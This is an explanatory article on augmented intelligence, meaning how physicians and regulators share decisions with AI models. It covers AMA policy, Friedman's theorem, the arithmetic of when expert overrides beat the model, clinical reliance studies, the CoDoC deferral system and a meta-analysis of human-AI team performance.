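# Augmented intelligence: how human experts and AI models share work in regulatory and clinical decisions

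## What augmented intelligence means and where the idea comes from

Augmented intelligence is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) should support expert judgement, not replace it. The term is most common in medicine, where several large physicians' organisations use it. The idea is older than the term and also has supporters in other fields, including drug regulation. Many of those supporters expect an expert and a model to make better decisions together than either would alone.

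The hard cases are those where the expert and the model disagree. Suppose a radiologist reads a screening mammogram (a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms) and finds nothing wrong, but a model gives the same image a high risk score and marks a small patch of tissue. The radiologist looks again, still sees nothing to worry about, and has to decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. If the model has the better record on images like this one, that's a reason to follow it. But the radiologist may know that a surgeon operated on that exact spot two years ago, and that scars can look like tumours. Augmented intelligence leaves the decision with the radiologist in both situations. Whether that helps the woman depends on how often radiologists are right when they overrule the model, which researchers can measure.

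### What the American Medical Association means by the term

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US physicians, adopted its first policy on AI in June 2018 and deliberately used the term "augmented intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* quotes the board's explanation that the phrase reflects "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making" when physicians work with computational methods. In the AMA's press release, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with a human clinician could advance care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone".

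The board and Ehrenfeld were making different claims. The board claimed that a physician with AI does better than the same physician without it, which is augmentation. Ehrenfeld claimed that the two together do better than either alone, which is synergy. Suppose a physician gets 70 out of 100 diagnoses right alone and 80 with a model, while the model alone gets 90. That is a large augmentation but not synergy, because the model alone gets 10 more diagnoses right than the two do together.

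The AMA's current wording implies neither claim. Its standing page on the subject, *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, uses the term for a way of thinking about AI that "focuses on AI's assistive role" and on designs that enhance human intelligence. This describes the software's purpose, and a tool could fit the description and still make its users perform worse. So it seems best to keep "augmented intelligence" for the arrangement in which AI supports an expert who still makes the decision, and to treat augmentation and synergy as results it may or may not produce.

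AMA policy also specifies who that expert must be. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, reprints the rules in a resolution to the association's private practice section. With few exceptions, medical decisions should have a "qualified human in the loop" who can override the model, and a qualified human is a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. Under the last condition, if physicians lose their unaided skill through years of using AI, which researchers call deskilling, they no longer meet the AMA's standard for supervising it.

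The term has spread, though not without argument. Delegates at one AMA annual meeting debated a resolution to make it the preferred name for AI and postponed the decision, according to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*. The World Medical Association took up the term in October 2025 (WMA's *World Physician Leaders Call for Ethical, Physician-Led Integration*, 2025). On 1 October 2026, a group of US organisations that included the AMA and the American College of Surgeons used it in the title of a joint declaration, ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). AI use has also grown, with more than 80% of US physicians telling the AMA in 2026 that they used it in their work, double the rate in 2023.

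### Friedman's "fundamental theorem"

The best-known statement of the idea in medical computing has suffered from the same confusion. In 2009 Charles Friedman, a scholar of biomedical informatics (the use of data and computing in medicine and biology), published what he called the field's "fundamental theorem". Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, quote its claim that someone working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than "that same person unassisted". Friedman later restated the theorem for informatics in general. Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman’s ‘what informatics is and isn’t’*, quote this later version, which also compares the same people on the same task with and without technology. Neither version includes a computer working alone in the comparison, so the theorem is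 a claim about augmentation only.

People often misquote Friedman's theorem. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, states it as the claim that human and computer combined will outperform "either alone". The article then presents as a refutation recent studies in which AI systems alone beat humans with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning. Those studies count against synergy but don't refute the theorem, since a physician using the model can do worse than the model alone and still do better than without it.

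Payne and colleagues state Friedman's theorem correctly, then propose a stronger one, in which a learning health system that "continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration" beats humans alone and AI alone. They call this an extension, but it adds a comparison with AI alone that Friedman had left out, and their article is a viewpoint with no data. The word "optimizes" is also a problem, because if a hospital's teams did worse than its AI alone, a defender could always reply that the hospital had not finished optimising.

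Maojo and Kulikowski also objected that the original isn't a theorem, because nobody can deduce it or falsify it. That seems fair to the general slogan but less fair to any particular use of it. Researchers can test whether a particular group of radiologists does better with a particular model, and sometimes the answer will be no. Friedman allowed for this in his corollaries, which were that the resource has to offer something the person doesn't already know, and that the outcome depends on an interaction nobody can predict in advance.

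Synergy does sometimes occur. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written patient cases. Mixed groups of humans and AI models were more accurate than humans or models alone, because the two made different mistakes, which cancelled out. But the researchers got this result by pooling answers that people and models had given separately. A physician who reads a model's answer before deciding may not gain in the same way.

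### Symbiosis, augmentation and the broken leg

Both claims were circulating half a century before the AMA's policy. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who went on to fund much of early US computer research, made the stronger one in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He proposed that people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider had logged his own working hours and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He expected the partnership to think better than any person alone or any machine of the day. He did not expect it to last forever, writing that machines might eventually outdo people at most of these functions and that the period of joint work before then could be ten years or 500.

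Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set a more modest aim in "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962), which was to make a person better at understanding and solving complex problems. He counted language, methods and training as part of the person's equipment, along with the machine. He compared a person using this equipment with the same person using worse equipment, and illustrated the difference by tying a pencil to a brick and showing how badly it slowed a writer down. Friedman made the same comparison 47 years later.

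Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, had already studied the alternative that Engelbart and Friedman left out, a statistical formula used without an expert. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same things, such as who would do well in training or who would reoffend after release from prison. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

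Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's age and habits, a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because the injury rules out the trip and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. The surgical scar in the mammogram case is a similar exception, provided the model had no access to the patient's history.

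Defenders of expert control rely heavily on broken-leg cases, which do exist, but experts see too many of them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that when clinicians were free to depart from the formula, their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 cases out of 100. Each override either fixes a mistake or creates one, so overrides help only if more than half of them fall on the formula's ten mistakes. An expert who picked cases at random would hit a mistake one time in ten. As formulas get better, experts have to be more selective for their overrides to help.

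### Chess teams

The most popular example of synergy comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, promoted "freestyle" chess, in which players may consult computers. A human-computer team in this form of the game is called a "centaur". In a 2005 online tournament, two amateurs running several ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

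That was a reasonable conclusion in 2005, but it no longer holds. By 2017, AI alone had surpassed even the best human-AI teams at chess, according to an August 2026 report in Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, on a JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and others. They think AI alone will probably also outperform human-AI teams at five cognitive tasks in medicine. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines, almost all top-level games now end in draws, so any remaining human contribution is hard to detect.

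The chess results may not carry over to medicine. A chess player and an engine both see the whole board, so the player can't know a decisive fact about the position that the engine lacks. In hospitals, such "broken-leg" cases are common. The history of centaur chess is still relevant, because the centaurs had a real advantage for about a decade and lost it when the engines improved. Synergy found with one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

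### Pitts and drug regulation

Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applied the argument to the approval and monitoring of medicines. In *Advancing 21st Century Regulatory Science via AI and HI*, an essay for the Food and Drug Law Institute in which "HI" means human intelligence, Pitts asks which of the two is stronger in specific circumstances, how they can work together, and what this means for how agencies develop and regulate treatments. Pitts considers it a mistake to ask which is more powerful in general.

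In Pitts's rough division of labour, AI can sift more data than any reviewer could read, including health records, social media and signals from wearable devices. It can also help recruit patients for trials and predict side effects once a drug is on the market. People then judge what the data mean when the evidence is thin. Pitts expects the regulator's job to become harder, because the software takes the routine work and leaves people with the questions that have no clear answer. He doesn't think this division of labour lets an agency shrink. He also thinks regulators must sometimes take risks or make leaps of faith, which machines cannot do.

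Pitts's main example is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, approved it over the objections of her senior staff, arguing that failing to approve a drug that works would have extreme consequences for these patients. Pitts rightly calls this a decision based on human intelligence, but the example doesn't show that the decision was correct. No model took part, the experts disagreed, and Pitts offers no later evidence about whether the drug helped. He also cites Kasparov's line about weak players and good processes without mentioning that chess engines had since overtaken human-computer teams.

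The essay is more solid on how AI could save time. Pitts and Robert Califf, the FDA commissioner whom he quotes, both expect AI to take over repetitive work and free reviewers to think. That could be true even if no single decision became more accurate. Because this claim is about workload, it needs different evidence from a claim of augmentation or synergy.

### Ways of dividing the work

"Human and AI together" can mean several quite different arrangements. These are the main ones, each with an example:

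- Advice alongside the case: a dermatologist sees a photograph of a mole and, next to it, the model's estimate of the chance of melanoma.
- AI as second reader: a radiologist records an opinion on a mammogram first, and the software then checks the same image and sends any disagreement back for another look.
- Sorting by risk: software moves head scans with signs of bleeding to the top of the queue, and a radiologist still reads every scan.
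- Deferral, a rule that sends each case to either the AI or the expert: the model alone reports the chest X-rays it scores as clearly normal, and a radiologist reports the rest.
- AI draft with human sign-off: a language model writes the summary of a clinic visit, and the physician corrects and signs it.

These arrangements differ in the order in which the expert and the model act, and the order probably matters. Using the model as a second reader leaves a record of what the expert thought before the model had any influence. Advice alongside the case leaves no such record, so nobody can say afterwards whether the expert would have reached the same conclusion without it. When a deferral rule sends a case to the model, no expert decides it, so deferral goes beyond augmented intelligence in the AMA's sense even though expert and model share the caseload. Sign-off stays within that sense on paper,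 because AMA policy forbids AI to generate records on a physician's behalf without that physician's "consent and final review", but the policy can't ensure that a busy physician reviews them carefully.

When US physicians bill for AI services, they encounter the AMA's own classification. *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts software by what it produces. Assistive software presents relevant data without a score or a conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and leaves the interpretation to the physician. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation and has three levels. At the first, a physician must accept or reject the recommendation. At the second, the physician has a chance to stop an action before it happens. At the third, the software starts treatment or tests by itself and continues unless a physician steps in. The term "augmentative"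 describes the kind of output and doesn't imply evidence that physicians do better with the software. The autonomous levels fit poorly with the policy the AMA adopted in June 2026, under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

### How to tell who was right

Researchers score an expert, a model or a team against an answer they treat as correct, called the reference standard. For a suspicious mammogram, it can be a biopsy result. For a woman who never had a biopsy, it is usually the absence of a cancer diagnosis over the next year or two. Where no such fact exists, researchers often use the verdict of an expert panel, so a model that is right when the panel is wrong gets marked as wrong. Decisions like Woodcock's are even harder to score because they depend partly on how much risk is acceptable, which no test result can determine.

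Two common measures of a test are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women at a screening clinic, ten have cancer. A radiologist flags eight of the ten (80% sensitivity) and clears 940 of the 990 healthy women (about 95% specificity). A model flags nine of the ten (90%) and clears 891 of the healthy women (90%). The model finds one more cancer but raises 49 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how many false alarms people are willing to accept to find one more cancer.

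This makes it easy to report synergy where there is none. Suppose the clinic calls a woman back whenever either the radiologist or the model flags a possible cancer. The pair will necessarily find at least nine cancers, and never fewer than the better of the two would find alone, but it will also raise at least 99 false alarms. Reporting only the sensitivity can make this team look superb. A fair test must include both sensitivity and false alarms, or a single measure that weighs them against each other.

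An expert with a model can also make two kinds of mistake that an expert working alone can't. Automation bias is following a wrong automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when the radiologist calls a woman back because of a high score, with the note about her surgery open on the screen. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. According to Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the topic find that people tend to distrust and override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithm is more accurate, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Training that only urges physicians to trust the model more would reduce under-reliance but increase automation bias. Physicians need a way to tell, case by case, when the model is likely to be wrong.

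## When a human and a model can together beat both: the theory

Overruling a model helps only when the physician fixes more mistakes than they create. This gets harder as the model improves, and also the more often the physician and the model are wrong about the same patients.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an expert and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. The expert alone gets 800 right and the AI alone gets 900. Suppose also that their errors are independent, which means that the expert does no worse on the cases the AI gets wrong than on any others. The expert is then right in 80% of the AI's 900 correct cases and in 80% of its 100 mistakes:

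- Both are right in 720 cases.
- Only the expert is right in 80.
- Only the AI is right in 180.
- Neither is right in 20.

A referee who always knew which answer to believe would get 980 cases right, so the ceiling for this pair is 98%, eight points above the AI alone. No hospital has such a referee. Instead, an expert sees the AI's answer and, when the two disagree, either accepts it or overrides it.

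Call h the share of the 80 cases in which the expert overrides the AI, and k the share of the 180. Every override among the 80 fixes a mistake and every override among the 180 creates one, so the team's accuracy is

0.90 + (80h − 180k) / 1,000.

Suppose the expert overrides the AI in half of the 80 cases (h = 0.5) and in a fifth of the 180 (k = 0.2). The overrides fix 40 mistakes and create 36, so the team scores 90.4%, which is barely synergy. If k rises to 0.3, the expert still fixes 40 mistakes but creates 54. Those 18 extra bad overrides in a thousand cases lower the team's score to 88.6%, which is worse than the AI alone.

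Both teams still show augmentation, since the expert alone scores 80%, but the expert could have reached 90% by copying all of the model's answers. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes this point about the many studies in which people improved with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. If they could have achieved the same gain by always following the AI, it is unclear why a person should be involved at all, except for ethical and legal reasons.

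The team breaks even with the AI when 80h equals 180k, or when h/k is 2.25. To do better than the AI, the team needs this expert to be more than 2.25 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. With the same expert and independent errors, the break-even ratio rises to 4.75 for an AI that is right 95% of the time and to almost 25 for one that is right 99% of the time.

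### When both make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is optimistic. A blurred image is hard for everyone, and a model trained on experts' labels may have learned some of their mistakes. Suppose the expert is still right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, but they fail together more often. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 760, only the expert in 40, only the AI in 140, and neither in 60. The correlation between their errors is now about 0.33, where 0 means independent.

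The ceiling falls from 98% to 94%, and the break-even ratio rises from 2.25 to 3.5. The expert with h = 0.5 and k = 0.2, who previously achieved synergy, now lowers the team's accuracy to 89.2%. Neither partner has become less accurate, so a hospital that had tested the two separately could not tell which of these situations it was in.

In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) tested how much an AI's errors overlap with a physician's. They compared a commercial AI with one emergency physician on eight kinds of finding, using chest X-rays of 920 emergency patients in Türkiye who also had a CT scan within four hours. Of the 1,232 findings that the CT confirmed, the AI caught 73% and the physician 62%. Both caught the same 45%, and at least one caught 90%. Those last two figures are almost exactly what independent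 errors would produce, so there was plenty of room for the two together to beat either alone.

Simple rules for combining the two readers' answers didn't improve on the AI's accuracy, though. Counting a finding as present whenever either reader reported it caught about 210 more real findings than the AI alone, but it also raised about 430 more false alarms, so overall accuracy fell from 93% to 90%. Requiring both readers to agree also gave about 90%. A hospital might still prefer the either-reader rule, because missing a collapsed lung is much worse than an unnecessary second look. The physician read the images without any clinical information, which probably understates what a physician can contribute. The physician also never saw the AI's answers, so the study measures how different the errors were, not how well a real team would do.

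*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) examined how much two partners can differ in accuracy and still benefit from combining their answers. "Complementarity" is the usual research term for synergy. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and truck, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks did the same task, and a statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two networks, or one of each. The correlation in underlying confidence was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Because of this lower correlation, a person could gain more from a somewhat less accurate network than from another person.

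But the mixed pairs beat both other kinds only in a fairly narrow range, where the person and the network were about equally accurate. Beating both is a stricter test than synergy, which only requires beating one person and one network. Even with the correlation set to zero, the theory limited how much the person and the network could differ in accuracy for the mixed pair to win. On the other hand, the people in this study never had to decide whether to override an answer. A computer merged the answers and could use confidence from both sides, which raised accuracy from 67.4% to 74.8% at the heaviest distortion. Physicians don't usually attach a confidence rating to their diagnoses, though it seems easy to ask for one.

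*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a cut-off for error correlation, above which no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better partner. Its formula applies only to partners who are barely better than chance, so it is no use for judging clinical teams. With accuracies of 80% and 90%, it gives a cut-off of 3.1, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The reasoning behind the cut-off is still plausible, because when errors overlap heavily, the remaining disagreements tend to be cases where both partners are close to guessing.

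Experts may also count shared information twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by five, which raises the chance of disease from 10% to 36%. The physician knows the test result, and the AI's estimate, also 36%, is based on the same result alone. A physician who treats that estimate as new evidence will multiply the odds by five again and arrive at 74%, even though the estimate adds no information.

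Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a mathematical model around this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of what the AI adds to the expert's knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. If the penalty is larger, an informative AI makes the expert worse. What happens as the AI improves then depends on how much of its information the expert already had:

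- With little overlap, advice helps from the start and the team beats both partners, until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI harms the expert. A stronger one produces synergy, and a stronger one still does better alone.
- With heavy overlap, the assisted expert is never the best choice. The expert should work without the AI until the AI can take over.

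All three paths end with the AI alone, assuming experts never get better at using it, though training might change that. The model also allows for very large gains. If a disease is so rare that neither the physician's evidence nor the AI's could justify treatment by itself, the two together can justify it if they are independent. The AI is then worth more to the physician than it would be alone.

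### Reliance patterns and the conditions for synergy

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give general conditions for synergy that don't depend on any particular accuracies. They record whether the expert's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right or wrong. This gives eight combinations, which they call reliance patterns. Here they are with the counts from the team that scored 90.4%:

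| Expert first | AI | Final decision | Name of the pattern | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance | 720 |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance | 40 |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance | 40 |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance | 144 |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance | 36 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance | 20 |
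| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance | 0 |

"Detrimental self-reliance" is what most people mean by under-reliance, and automation bias would fall under "detrimental over-reliance."

Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer on which the expert and the AI agree, so that the last two rows are empty. Synergy then occurs exactly when two conditions hold. The first, which Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction, is that the expert was right more often than wrong in the cases where the expert's answer prevailed over the AI's (40 against 36 here). The second, Algorithmic Correction, is that the AI was right more often than wrong in the cases where its answer prevailed (144 against 40). When the AI is more accurate than the expert, Human Correction alone is necessary and sufficient for synergy, because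 Algorithmic Correction follows from it. Human Correction is the same condition as the break-even rule, with 80h greater than 180k.

If the last two rows aren't empty, the conditions need an adjustment. The adjustment is the number of cases the team got wrong when both partners were right, minus the number it got right when both were wrong. The team's right answers must outnumber its wrong ones by more than this difference, both in the cases where the expert prevailed and in those where the AI did.

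These theorems follow from adding up the rows of the table, so no experiment could contradict them, and anyone who can fill in the table already knows whether the team achieved synergy. They are still useful for explaining why a team failed. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer, then decided. In the table below, h is the share of cases in which clinicians kept their own answer, out of those where only they were right, and k is the same share out of those where only the AI was right. Both can be calculated from the published counts.

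| Task | Expert alone | AI alone | Together | h | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
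| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Clinicians did better with AI in all seven, which is augmentation. Synergy appeared only in the three where clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. The largest gain, in spinal X-rays, deserves less weight than the others because the study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes clinicians' willingness to correct it and they miss the broken-leg cases in which it errs. Their own counts suggest that clinicians were instead too reluctant to change their answers. In the four failures, when only the clinician was right, clinicians kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. The teams failed because clinicians also kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. In the knee study, they were right to hold out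 against the AI 202 times and wrong to do so 238 times. Stubbornness would need a different remedy from deference, since making the AI less persuasive, or making its advice harder to accept, might easily make stubbornness worse.

The design may have contributed to the stubbornness, since people tend to defend an answer they have just committed to. In five of the seven datasets the AI was simulated, so clinicians had no real product to become familiar with.

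### The no-free-lunch theorem

If experts are bad at deciding when to override, a formula could do it for them. It could average the expert's probability with the AI's, or go with whichever of the two is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no formula of this kind is safe in every setting. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, counts every error equally, and uses four definitions:

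- An agent (a person or a model) is calibrated if its probabilities match the facts. Of all the cases to which it gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out to be positive.
- A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities, and nothing else, into a yes or a no.
- A strategy is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible setting with calibrated agents.
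- A strategy is non-collaborative if it always gives the same agent's answer, whatever the others think, so long as no agent's probability is exactly 0 or 1. (When that agent is at exactly 50%, the strategy must break the tie the same way every time.)

The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Any rule that really combines two opinions will, in some setting, do worse than both of the people or models that gave them.

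A small example, loosely based on the proof, shows how this happens even when both agents are perfectly calibrated. A clinic has 55 patients, of whom 45 are ill and 10 are healthy. The AI recognises five of the ill patients with certainty. It can't tell the other 50 apart, and since 40 of them are ill, it gives each an 80% chance of being ill. The expert recognises those 40 with certainty but can't separate the AI's five from the ten healthy patients, so gives each of these 15 a 33% chance. The expert alone makes five errors and the AI alone makes ten.

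Suppose the decision now follows whoever is more confident. For the ten healthy patients, the AI's 80% is further from 50% than the expert's 33%, so the rule calls them all ill and makes ten errors. If the expert and the AI swap roles in a second clinic of the same size, each makes 15 errors alone over both clinics, and the rule makes 20. Averaging the probabilities gives the same result. The AI's 80% was accurate on average across all 50 patients but badly wrong for the ten about whom the expert had doubts, and the rule could not account for that.

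The theorem shows that rules using a fresh probability for every case can't guarantee synergy. It doesn't show that synergy is impossible or even rare. Many of these rules will do well in many hospitals, but nobody can know which hospitals without further information. Campagner and colleagues cite the theorem as if it showed that synergy is impossible or rare for rules that look only at the partners' overall accuracy. The proof also doesn't involve the human biases that make real teams worse.

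Peng and colleagues describe three ways around the theorem. First, a calibrated partner who is completely certain, not just 95% sure, is always safe to follow, so one partner can make all the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious errors. Second, independent errors help, which is why juries and crowds can work, but an expert and an AI can't be assumed to make independent errors. Third, data on both partners answering the same cases can be used to learn when each is right. The theorem also does not cover other ways of scoring. If the score is the squared error of a probability, averaging the two partners' probabilities is never worse than the worse partner.

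*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for numerical forecasts. If the AI's signal tracks the truth to some minimum degree, and the expert's and the AI's errors are not positively correlated, then adding a suitable multiple of the AI's signal to the expert's forecast will beat the expert alone. This guarantees augmentation but not synergy. The condition on errors is also demanding, because people and networks were positively correlated even in the photograph experiment, where a person and a network differed more than two people did.

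### Learning to defer

Deferral puts learning from joint data into practice. A program estimates whether the expert or the AI is more likely to be right about each case and assigns it accordingly. If the program sends the expert a share h of the 80 cases that only the expert gets right, and a share k of the 180 that only the AI gets right, accuracy is 0.90 + (80h − 180k)/1,000, the same formula as for overrides. How the program assigns the other 740 cases doesn't affect accuracy, but it greatly affects the expert's workload.

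The best-known medical example is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, which researchers at Google and DeepMind describe in Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. It works as an add-on to an existing diagnostic AI and never sees an image. It goes through these steps:

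1. Collect past cases with three facts about each, namely the AI's confidence score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true answer from a biopsy or another test.
2. For each level of the score, estimate how often the AI and the clinician are right, separately for patients with and without the disease. Cancers are rare, so the program smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores.
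3. Choose how much weight to give to sensitivity and how much to specificity, and use it to work out at which scores the clinician has the advantage.
4. For a new patient, run the AI. If the score falls where the clinician has the advantage, send the case to the clinician. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

Typically the AI keeps the very low and very high scores and the clinician gets the middle.

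The researchers tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. British screening uses two readers, with a third opinion where needed. One version of CoDoC, which deferred to this whole procedure, correctly cleared 96.9% of healthy women, compared with 96.1% for the readers, and found about the same share of cancers. It also cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case and performed better than the AI alone.

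The benefit is less clear at another setting, which detected 71.0% of the cancers, compared with 67.6% for the readers, but cleared only 95.1% of healthy women. In this group, that means about 14 more cancers detected and 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count the specificity as "non-inferior" because they had allowed a margin of five percentage points. That margin is very loose for screening because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

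The results for tuberculosis are more informative about the limits. The task was to decide from a chest X-ray who needed a laboratory test, using records of almost 24,000 people at three centres in Dhaka and five commercial AI systems. CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5 points for three of the systems but didn't help the two most accurate. To find out whether a better deferral rule would have helped, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it divide the scores into as many as ten regions. It still gained almost nothing. Radiologists may well have been right in some cases where the two best systems were wrong, but the AI's confidence score didn't show which cases these were.

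All of this evidence comes from simulation. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and note that none of it took place in a real clinic. The simulation reused the opinion a radiologist had given on each woman years earlier. This assumes the radiologist would give the same opinion under CoDoC, which may not be true. Radiologists would no longer see the easy cases, and they would know that the AI had been unsure about every image they read. They might become more careful, recall far more women, or tire sooner. A trial that randomly assigned women to CoDoC or ordinary reading would capture these reactions and any problems with software or scheduling, which the simulation leaves out.

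### Is synergy the right goal?

The 90.4% team would get four more cases in every thousand right than the AI alone. If the expert spends five minutes on each case, those thousand cases take 83 hours, or about 21 hours for each extra correct answer. A hospital short of radiologists might reasonably use those hours elsewhere. Another might just as reasonably keep even the 88.6% team, which has no synergy, because it wants a person who can explain the decision to the patient and answer for it.

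Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, collect objections to synergy. Synergy doesn't measure the size of a gain or the time, training and effort it takes. It compares the team only with its own members, so two poor decision-makers can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together. It doesn't account for fairness, robustness or accountability, and an average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients. It isn't backed by a good theory of how people and AI reconcile their answers. Nobody can observe it when it would be most useful, because measuring it requires the true answers, and a physician who had those wouldn't need the AI.

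Ferrario and colleagues still defend the idea of complementarity, drawing on reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A patient can't check a diagnosis, but can reasonably accept it if the procedure behind it has a good record. On this view, a history of synergy is one piece of evidence that a particular team, doing a particular task in a particular way, is reliable. Other evidence includes whether performance holds up after software updates and whether the people involved are competent. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to aim for "efficient" complementarity, which takes into account the resources a gain requires as well as its size.

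This reply answers the complaint about timing well. No one knows at the moment of decision whether a blood test is right about a particular patient either, but its record is still a good reason to rely on it. The reply is weaker on why synergy in particular should be the evidence. A patient has good reason to believe a team that scores 97%, even if its AI scores 98% alone and the team therefore has no synergy. A team that scores 58% when its members score 52% and 55% has synergy, but a patient should get another opinion. The team's own accuracy justifies belief in its diagnosis. Synergy matters when a hospital chooses between using the team, the expert alone and the AI alone, and the hospital must also weigh cost, speed and accountability.

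## What pooled experiments show about human-AI teams

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. On average, people with an AI did better than people without one (augmentation), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (no synergy). Results varied enormously between experiments and depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone.

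### How the pooling worked

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. The search returned 5,126 papers, and 74 of them met these rules:

- The paper describes an original experiment in which people and an AI do a task together.
- It gives a score for the people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together.
- It gives the number of participants and how much their scores varied, or enough information to calculate this.
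- It is in English and went through peer review.

Many experiments tested several versions of a tool or measured success in several ways, so the 74 papers produced 370 results. The second rule matters most because it makes it possible to test for synergy. The rules also exclude some relevant work, including studies of tasks that neither humans nor AI can do alone and simulations like the one that tested CoDoC.

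The experiments measured success in different units, such as percentages, error sizes and quality ratings. Vaccaro and colleagues put them on one scale with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

g = J × (team average − comparison average) / standard deviation

J corrects for small samples. With N participants in two groups, it is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9), which is close to 1 unless the experiment is very small. Suppose physicians average 74% alone and 80% with AI, with a standard deviation of 10 points across individual scores. Then g is about 0.6. If the standard deviation were 20 points, g would be about 0.3, even though the gain in correct diagnoses would be the same. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but a hospital can't tell from those labels how many more patients would get the right diagnosis.

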